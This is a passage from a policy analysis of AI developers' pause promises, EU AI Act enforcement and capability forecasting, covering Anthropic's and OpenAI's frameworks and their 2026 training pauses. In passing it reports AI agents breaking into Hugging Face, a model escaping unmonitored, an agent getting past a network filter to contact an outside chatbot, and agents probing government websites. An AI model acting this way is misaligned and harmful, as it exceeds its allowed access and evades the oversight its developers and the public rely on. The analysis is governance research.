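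Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This seems to conflict with the guidelines. If the Commission will not apply the rules to a model in testing, it seems unlikely to apply them to one that is five weeks into pretraining. Yet Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's lifecycle.

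Both statements could be correct if the duties begin with the training run but the Commission enforces them only after the model reaches the market or causes harm there. The Commission could then examine how the company managed risks during training, since signatories must keep track of their key decisions. But any order to improve the safeguards would usually come after the run finished.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that both companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of their model's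 involvement. A company that monitors its agents poorly may therefore have longer to report.

The Commission also wanted to know how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, although some outlets had called the earlier requests an investigation.

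Uuk also summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers ask the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about things like compute use and test results. Checking compute plans would also help the AI Office enforce the framework deadline, which depends on when the company knew its model would cross the threshold.

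## Company promises to pause training

AI companies began making pause promises before the EU AI Act or the state laws existed. In a pause promise, a company commits not to start or continue training unless stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and 16 companies made a joint one in May 2024. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training, so we can compare what they did with what they had promised.

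### The parts of a pause promise

A company that promises to pause sets a condition under which it must stop, such as having a model that can help novices build a biological weapon while the model's weights are still poorly protected. Someone has to decide whether the evidence, usually test results, is good enough to show that the condition is met. Depending on the promise, the company is then barred from starting a training run, continuing one or releasing the model. The promise may also include exceptions.

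A company that promises only not to release a dangerous model can still train it, keep the weights and let its staff use it. A company that promises not to continue training must stop if a test gives an alarming result, so the strength of the promise depends on when the company tests the model. A promise not to start training is the most demanding, because the company has to judge the risks of a model that does not exist yet. If the people who judge the evidence also planned the training run, they may be tempted to treat a doubtful result as a pass.

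### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, made a joint promise about when to stop development. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), they agreed, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards could not keep risks below certain thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists organisations that joined later.

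The word "develop" is broad enough to cover both starting a training run and continuing one. But each company sets its own thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company's published framework would define the risks it considered "intolerable" and how it would avoid them. A company could set its threshold so high that none of its planned models would reach it. Each company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and the promise applies only if they "cannot" keep the risk down. A company with unfinished safeguards could argue that they will keep the risk down once they are ready, and train in the meantime.

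The commitments are voluntary and appear to have still been in place in December 2026. They apply to Google DeepMind and Meta regardless of what their own frameworks contain. As of 2025, Meta's framework was firmer than Google DeepMind's. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level if it could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind wrote only that its response to an alarming test result might include pausing further development.

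### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), describes the original 2023 version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Taken literally, this commits Anthropic not to start training such a model until those safeguards are in place. To keep that commitment, Anthropic would have to know before training whether the model would be capable of catastrophic harm, and it relied on tests of existing models to find out.

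According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company at first ran those tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute combines training compute with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both increases it ninefold. The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold margin between a tested model and the next capability threshold.

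Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it removed the sixfold margin and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that the model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explained that frequent testing had left its staff too little time to test thoroughly, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin. These explanations are reasonable, but the changes made it harder for outsiders to tell when the company had to pause training.

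A company can also make a pause less likely by lowering the safeguards it counts as adequate. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to keep out. Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly affected it. Anthropic still promised not to train without adequate safeguards, but it could now keep that promise with less security.

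### Why a test usually restrains the next run

Suppose the company in the earlier example finishes pretraining on day 85, tests the base model and finds that it has crossed a biological threshold. The company has promised not to train such models without stronger security, which it has not built. It can still postpone post-training and its next pretraining run, but it has already trained the dangerous base model, and the weights have been at risk for weeks.

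Testing during the run narrows this gap, but how much depends on when the tests happen. If the company's last tested model used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods have not improved, a run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the fourfold increase that triggers a test only on the last day of pretraining. If its methods have become three times as efficient, the test happens at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on day 29.

Anthropic's original margin partly avoided this problem. To pass a test, a model had to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold, and the next test came after a fourfold increase. That left a margin of at least 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) at the next test, so the company could stop before the model became dangerous. This works only if the company can estimate the distance to the threshold, and it fails if an ability appears suddenly. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed margin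 with informal staff estimates of the effect of further scaling.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's general promise to pause training. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the more demanding industry-wide list on its own.

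Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one paused to build safeguards and the others carried on without any, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development. The company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry. Anthropic says this could leave the world less safe than if that company had kept going. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

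Critics' first objection was that Anthropic broke its promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company in advance. If so, the policy failed when it was needed, since such a promise is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Other companies may also ask why they should promise something that Anthropic would not.

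A second objection is that Anthropic may not need to lead the race to influence other companies. Its argument assumes that a careful company does more good at the front than further back. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that if Anthropic can influence others from second place, it would lose less by falling behind than its argument suggests, and that staying ahead encourages others to race too.

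Even if we accept Anthropic's argument, it only justifies an exception to the old promise for cases where competitors are advancing without strong safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and applied the exception once it had evidence of such competitors. Instead, it made delay depend on evidence that competitors are either far behind or careful.

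Anthropic still wants the industry to be able to stop together. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and it planned to work on the systems a credible pause would need. In a report the day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. Amodei has since written that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This resembles a promise to pause, but it doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company.

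### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have remained in force in December. An appendix contains two commitments to delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further.

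| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
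| a competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No |
| it cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | Probably not, though it must use its judgement |

The third row describes the case in which a pause promise would be hardest to keep, and a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. In the fourth row, uncertainty also releases Anthropic. This reverses the approach of several developers in 2025, who treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards.

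The promise in the first row is also limited in time. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs a year to build adequate safeguards, its lead will run out long before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic may then resume training with the risk still uncontained.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk assessment and any development plans that follow from it. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors already create much of the risk, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company must explain the argument in a public report. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

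The policy explicitly allows Anthropic to pause in other cases, and the company writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it does not promise to. State attorneys general may be unable to enforce even the firmer commitments, because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic's commitment in the first row is a second exception to the problem of late tests, because it begins when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, which can be before the model exists. The research threshold is also met if Anthropic expects the pace of progress to double, even if it has not yet measured a doubling. Anthropic could therefore be committed to a delay based on its own expectations.

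According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a filing of 10 November 2026 for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say when it expected them.

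This did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. At this threshold, Anthropic has committed to keep records of all critical development work, do ambitious security research, test its models for misaligned behaviour and publish the results with outside review. It must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds, and the filing did not announce that either did. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

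The expectation may even have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the threshold, though it agreed the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they were not. If the models were past the threshold, Anthropic recognised this almost four months later.

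Anthropic had revised the threshold a week before that date. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI makes that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of AI dramatically improving itself, and a steady trend may continue as it is. The distinction is coherent, but a promise to pause is weak if the company can redefine the condition when it is close to being met.

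### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. It classified models by how dangerous they were after the company had added safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk, and would continue developing one only if its risk was "high" or lower. The second rule was a promise to pause development of any model that remained at "critical" risk.

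OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced an earlier version in April 2025. OpenAI can now release a model that reaches the High threshold if it has taken steps to reduce the danger. Under the framework, OpenAI should not continue training a model that reaches the Critical threshold without the safeguards required during development. This condition depends on what OpenAI has found out about the model, so it usually applies only after much of the training has been done.

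The 2025 framework also has an exception for competitors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not increase. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model at the Critical level if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI adopted this version of the competitor argument ten months before Anthropic adopted its own. OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect, because it requires a competitor to have already released a model, while under Anthropic's policy a competitor that is merely close can be enough.

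In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards "across training and deployment". The April 2025 version still appears to have been in force in December. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* calls the next version the bigger test, since OpenAI could make its emergency measures permanent requirements or leave them as one-time decisions.

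### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped running its advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks.

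OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Many other workloads stayed paused until their environments met the new security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that this would take as long as it took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

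The two triggers were the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach that threshold.

The framework probably required part of the pause. If Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI had to have safeguards for its development, and pausing Astra workloads that lacked them was a natural way to comply. But the two-week pause covered its latest models for deployment generally, and OpenAI did not cite a clause requiring it to stop. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The framework seems to have been one reason for the pause, while the company's managers decided how much to stop and for how long.

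The August pauses also show where the timing gap can be smaller. OpenAI had already trained the models that broke into Hugging Face, so pausing could not undo that training. But models are trained in several stages, and a developer that finds evidence about a model during reinforcement learning can pause the rest of that model's training as well as the next model's. This requires the company to be monitoring the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

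OpenAI did not publish a forecast of what its largest run would produce. But it held back a run partly because of what the resulting model might do, and it mentioned "signals" from the progress of upcoming models. The smaller runs gave it some evidence in advance. They could reveal bad behaviour already present at a smaller scale, but not an ability that would appear only in the larger run.

By 25 September OpenAI had stopped more work, announcing that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had got past a network filter during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites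 during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to what its agents had already done rather than to a forecast.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed run

Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its later decision to delay pretraining is a better test of a requirement that applies before training, because the run had not begun.

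The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* puts that delay at at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it was not caused by a safety incident or a credible suspicion of one, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

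Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay. Amodei presented it as voluntary, and the company had not announced that either of the policy's conditions about competitors applied. The delay may have been based partly on Anthropic's expectation, disclosed on 10 November, that AI would double the pace of progress. But Amodei did not say that the delay resulted from this expectation, and he did not forecast what the next model would be able to do. Anthropic will decide for itself when its progress is good enough to end the delay.

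Both companies therefore stopped work without waiting for their competitors to stop. This somewhat weakens Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because a leading company could evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks. It doesn't refute that reason, which mainly concerns a pause long enough for competitors to overtake the company. A promise with no time limit could require a year's delay, and neither company has paused for that long.

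Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitments among the company's failures. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including holding back an earlier model called Mythos and filtering biological material aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts cautiously when nothing obliges it to, but it gives less assurance about a future training run, because the company could decide differently.

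On 30 November Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, though he said Anthropic might lengthen it. The rule covers the use of a finished model, so it does not limit the training run that produced it, but it can slow work on the next one. The wait applies to every new frontier model, however close Anthropic's competitors are. It applies whether or not a test has shown the model to be dangerous, which avoids the usual dispute about evidence.

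## Capability forecasts: who must make them and how good they are

California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to predict what their models will be able to do. The EU expects some predictions, but what it expects varies by company. A prediction can also bring a company's own safety commitments into effect, even though nobody outside the company can check it. This happened when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold.

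### Four estimates that people call forecasts

Suppose the company in the earlier examples, which plans to pretrain a model with 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is worried about biological weapons. It tests for the danger with a benchmark scored out of 100 and sets the threshold at 50. Before the run, its staff could write down four estimates.

| Estimate | What the company might write | Who should make it in the EU |
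|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The run will use 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers planning a large pretraining run |
| Benchmark score | The planned model will score 42, give or take 10 | Providers who argue before training that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced |
| Date of crossing a threshold | There is an even chance that one of our models will pass 50 within ten months | Signatories of the Code of Practice with systemic-risk models |
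| Safety margin | We will treat any model that scores 40 as if it had scored 50 | The same signatories |

The compute estimate measures how much arithmetic goes into training the model. Regulators use it as a rough sign of ability, but two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in virology ability if one developer filtered its training data. The predicted score applies to one planned model, while the predicted date applies to the whole company, since any of its models could be the first to cross the threshold. The safety margin adjusts the test result of an existing model.

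Only the score and the date are capability forecasts. A safety margin is similar because it has to allow for improvements after the test. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, the margins also allow for the possibility that testers fail to draw out a model's full ability or that users get around its safeguards. But a company applies the margin after a test, when it has already chosen the model's training data.

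### Timelines under the Code of Practice

The clearest requirement to forecast is Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. For each systemic risk it has divided into tiers, a signatory must estimate when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and work with other providers. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

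The forecast covers the date when the company will have the model, which may be months before the company releases it. A company that expects to finish a dangerous model in March, use it internally and release it in September should give March as its estimate.

The company makes one estimate per risk, however many training runs it plans. If it has tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, it must make two estimates, and neither has to mention a particular run. A company planning one run for January and a much larger one for June could write "between June and December" without saying which model it means. But signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and record in a changelog how and why they changed them. A company that decides to double the size of its next model would probably have to revise its dates, and the AI Office could then compare the old and new forecasts.

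A first-time provider may make its first forecast after training has begun, because the forecast is part of the framework, which the Code allows the provider to confirm up to four weeks after the notice. In the earlier timetable, this deadline fell 35 days into the run, too late for the company to use the forecast to choose its data.

Many of the signatories on the European Commission's list probably don't have to make forecasts yet, since the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta and DeepSeek, don't have to either, because the AI Act itself does not require them to estimate when a model will reach a higher tier.

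A wrong forecast does not by itself break the Code. In a recital, the signatories recognise that what they tell the AI Office about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". A company that gives no estimate, or gives one without reasons, is in a weaker position than one whose reasoned estimate turns out to be a year off. This is sensible, because companies would otherwise have a strong reason to forecast as vaguely as possible.

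Companies have some reason to forecast a wide range of dates. The framework must describe the safeguards that the company would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", but no clause requires the company to have them ready by the date it forecast. The closest requirement is Measure 4.2, under which a signatory must act before continuing development if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. A company that has written "probably within three months" and has no suitable safeguards has given the AI Office good evidence that it foresaw the problem. Writing "between three months and four years" would be legally safer, though not safer in other ways. The Code sets no maximum width for a range, so the AI Office would have to challenge the reasoning behind it.

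### From a date to a training run

For each risk in METR's template, the developer fills in the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current highest tier. These dates make the forecast more useful for planning than a range alone would.

Suppose the company gives 4, 10 and 20 months for cyberattacks. Its next training run will finish in 6 months, and the stronger security that the higher tier calls for will take 9 months to build. If we assume that the probability rises steadily between the company's dates, the chance of crossing by month 6 is

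10% + (2 ÷ 6) × 40% ≈ 23%

and the chance of crossing by month 9 is

10% + (5 ÷ 6) × 40% ≈ 43%

Even if the company starts the security work today, there is a 43% chance that it will have a model above its current tier before finishing. If it waits for a test to show that a model has passed that tier, thieves will have up to nine months to try to steal the weights. Nobody could calculate such a percentage from a range of "4 to 20 months" alone.

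The 23% is the chance that at least one of the company's models will have crossed the threshold by then. It equals the chance for the planned run only if no other model could cross first. A company that is also applying more reinforcement learning to an older base model would have to divide the probability between that model and the planned one.

The dates depend heavily on assumptions about the pace of progress. METR's example of a cyber tier is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If the company's best model now manages one-hour challenges, it has to improve eightfold, or double three times. When the length of challenge doubles every *d* months, the wait is

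*d* × log₂(8 ÷ 1) = 3*d* months

The company will reach the tier in 12 months if the length doubles every 4 months, and in 21 months if it doubles every 7. The nine-month difference is as long as the whole security project, which is a good reason for the Code to require the assumptions as well as the date.

METR's template requires security capable of stopping most malicious attackers "before developing a model that reaches this risk tier", and it includes filtering hazardous biological and chemical data to help keep a model below the tier. To comply, a company that adopted this wording would have to predict what its next training run would produce. The Code doesn't require companies to adopt the template, and METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

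### Pooled forecasts and the AI Office

Companies that have signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. On 27 March 2026 the taskforce discussed how to make the forecasts. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view that they could update regularly and use in their risk assessments. Research organisations also presented forecasting methods, and CADE expected further work to clarify how companies would apply them.

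Pooling has two attractions. A company may be more willing to share a date if outsiders see only the combined figure, and some individual errors cancel out. If *n* companies each make errors with a standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two companies' errors is *r*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If four companies' forecast dates are each typically wrong by six months and their errors are independent, the average of the four dates is typically wrong by only three months. But the companies read the same research and extrapolate from many of the same public benchmarks, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 4.7 months with four companies and 4.3 months with twenty.

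An industry average can also mislead the leading developer, which most needs the forecast. If three developers expect to reach the next tier in 6, 12 and 18 months, the average is 12, and a leader that relied on it would prepare six months late. Measure 1.1(2)(c) deals with this reasonably well, because it lets signatories consider aggregate forecasts but still requires each to estimate when it will have such a model itself. Pooled forecasts would be more useful for checking assumptions, for example if one company expected progress to be half as fast as everyone else did.

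The AI Office does not appear to have published a pooled forecast or instructions for making one. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that it discussed monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because of competitors. The AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Mondaq's list of topics for the first formal requests for information, in late August, does not include forecasts either.

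At the July meeting, the AI Office said companies should use the clauses about competitors only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses can also depend on forecasts. For instance, Anthropic's commitment to delay development depends partly on whether a competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic has to predict this with far less information than it has about its own plans.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives fuller guidance on another part of the Code, the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the commitment and includes a detailed checklist. Companies must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A company could apply this division to its forecasts by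 having one team make them and another check them. Otherwise the managers who want to start a training run may also be the people who estimate how dangerous the resulting model will be.

The AI Office also needs people who can judge the forecasts it receives. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to track frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They proposed a foresight unit with strong technical staff. Without a unit like this, the office could check that a forecast contains assumptions but would struggle to tell whether they were plausible.

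### Forecasts that a model will be weak

The EU's other request for a forecast applies when a provider argues that its model, though above 10²⁵ FLOP, won't be among the most advanced and so should be exempt from the systemic-risk duties. Under paragraph 35 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider should give the information it has about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including actual or forecast benchmark results. The forecasts might come from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe features such as the architecture, training data and tools they expect the model to use.

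A provider that makes this argument before training has no results yet, so in practice it needs a forecast. But the guidelines mention only information "available" to the provider, and don't clearly require it to make a forecast if it doesn't already have one.

Like the limited duty exemption in the early drafts of SB 1047, this procedure rewards a company for predicting that its model will be weak. Several rules protect the Commission against optimistic claims. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can't rely on safeguards, because a dangerous model with good filters still counts as a model with systemic risk. Its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves seriously incomplete, incorrect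 or misleading, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

A remaining weakness is that once the Commission has accepted the argument, the provider no longer has to evaluate the model under the rules on systemic risk. If the forecast was too low, the provider may find out only through tests it chooses to run.

The standard for comparison also rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission considers which models are the most advanced at the time of the notice. Suppose the best model today scores 60 on a relevant benchmark, and a company plans one that will score 62 when it finishes in five months. The company would probably fail if it made its argument today, even though the leaders may have reached 75 by the time its model is finished. A company whose planned model will score 42 has a much better case. As with SB 1047, the procedure mainly helps companies well behind the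 leaders, while the developers whose forecasts would be most informative have no reason to use it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, does not estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier. It describes three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. The full framework may contain the estimates, since the Code requires them there and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

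Outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's forecasts because the dates are confidential. Its highest cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, which appears to correspond to the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the summary in May 2026 and concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. If its full framework had put that tier two years away, that would be strong evidence that its method detected progress too slowly, but if it had given a date in the autumn, other companies might want to copy the method.

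OpenAI has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of models to interfere in elections. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and prefers to address it by monitoring after release. Measure 1.1(2)(c) covers only risks with tiers, so a company does not have to estimate a date for a risk without them. The AI Office could still question whether the company should have defined tiers.

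The document is more specific about uncertainty in tests. When OpenAI tries to draw out a model's abilities, it treats the result of a single attempt as a lower bound, because better prompting and supporting software may reveal more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These safety margins help with a model that OpenAI has already trained.

Anthropic's threshold for automating research is unusual because a forecast can trigger the commitments attached to it. They apply once Anthropic believes that AI will double the pace of progress, even without a test result.

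Anthropic's November announcement would not have satisfied the Code if it had been the company's only estimate, because it did not include a date, assumptions or uncertainties. METR's template classifies the automation of AI research as a loss-of-control risk, which signatories must always analyse. If Anthropic does the same, the AI Office should have a fuller version of the estimate.

### From small models to a planned one

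When developers want to predict how well a planned model will perform, they often begin with its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss usually falls smoothly as training compute grows, so they can train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the small models.

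Suppose a model trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP has a removable loss of 0.40, and *b*, the slope of the curve, is estimated at 0.05. The planned model uses a hundred times as much compute, so its removable loss should be 0.40 × 100^(−0.05), or about 0.32. If the estimate of *b* were off by 10% and the true value were 0.045 or 0.055, the removable loss would still be between 0.31 and 0.33, close to the company's prediction.

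But no safety threshold depends on the loss. Companies want to know whether the model can carry out a dangerous task, and success at a long task can rise steeply while the loss falls gradually. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes it in 12% of attempts (0.90²⁰). At 95% per step it finishes in 36%, and at 97% in 54%. A forecaster who expects 95% per step, but thinks 93% or 97% plausible, must allow for anything from 23% to 54% on the whole task. Real tasks are less tidy because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but its ability to do so can also change between a small model and a large one.

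Post-training makes prediction harder still. A curve fitted to pretraining runs leaves out what the model will gain from reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing power when it is used. The developer could fit a separate curve for these gains, but if it changes its methods between the small models and the large one, the curve will describe only the old methods.

A company could predict a model's benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about whether the model would help someone build a weapon. METR warns in its template that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to a model's capacity for real-world harm. OpenAI similarly says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

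### The record so far

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports how accurate participants in the group's public 2025 survey were. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

This evidence supports using the combined judgement of many people to forecast benchmark scores a year ahead. It is weaker evidence about the forecasts the Code requires, because each company makes its own and they concern dangers that may have no good public test. A combined forecast can also be right on average but far off on individual benchmarks. If a company is planning safeguards against cyberattacks, it helps little that an error in its cyberattack forecast is offset by an opposite error in biology.

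The error on revenue could matter for safety too, because companies use revenue to pay for chips. A forecaster who underestimates revenue may also underestimate how much compute the next models will get, and so expect them to cross a threshold later than they will.

Companies sometimes have difficulty telling whether a model has already crossed a capability threshold, as the doubts about Anthropic's July models showed. If experts cannot be sure whether a model has crossed it, nobody can accurately score a forecast of the crossing date. A forecast is easier to check if the company states in advance which test result would count as crossing.

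Building a track record would also take a long time. A forecaster who gives many events a 20% chance is well calibrated if about one in five of them happens, but a company that updates its forecasts for three risks once a year produces only three results a year, and six such companies would produce 18. A shared archive of old forecasts, which the AI Office could assemble from the frameworks it receives, might be more useful than a pooled estimate of the next date.

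### When a 21% chance is enough

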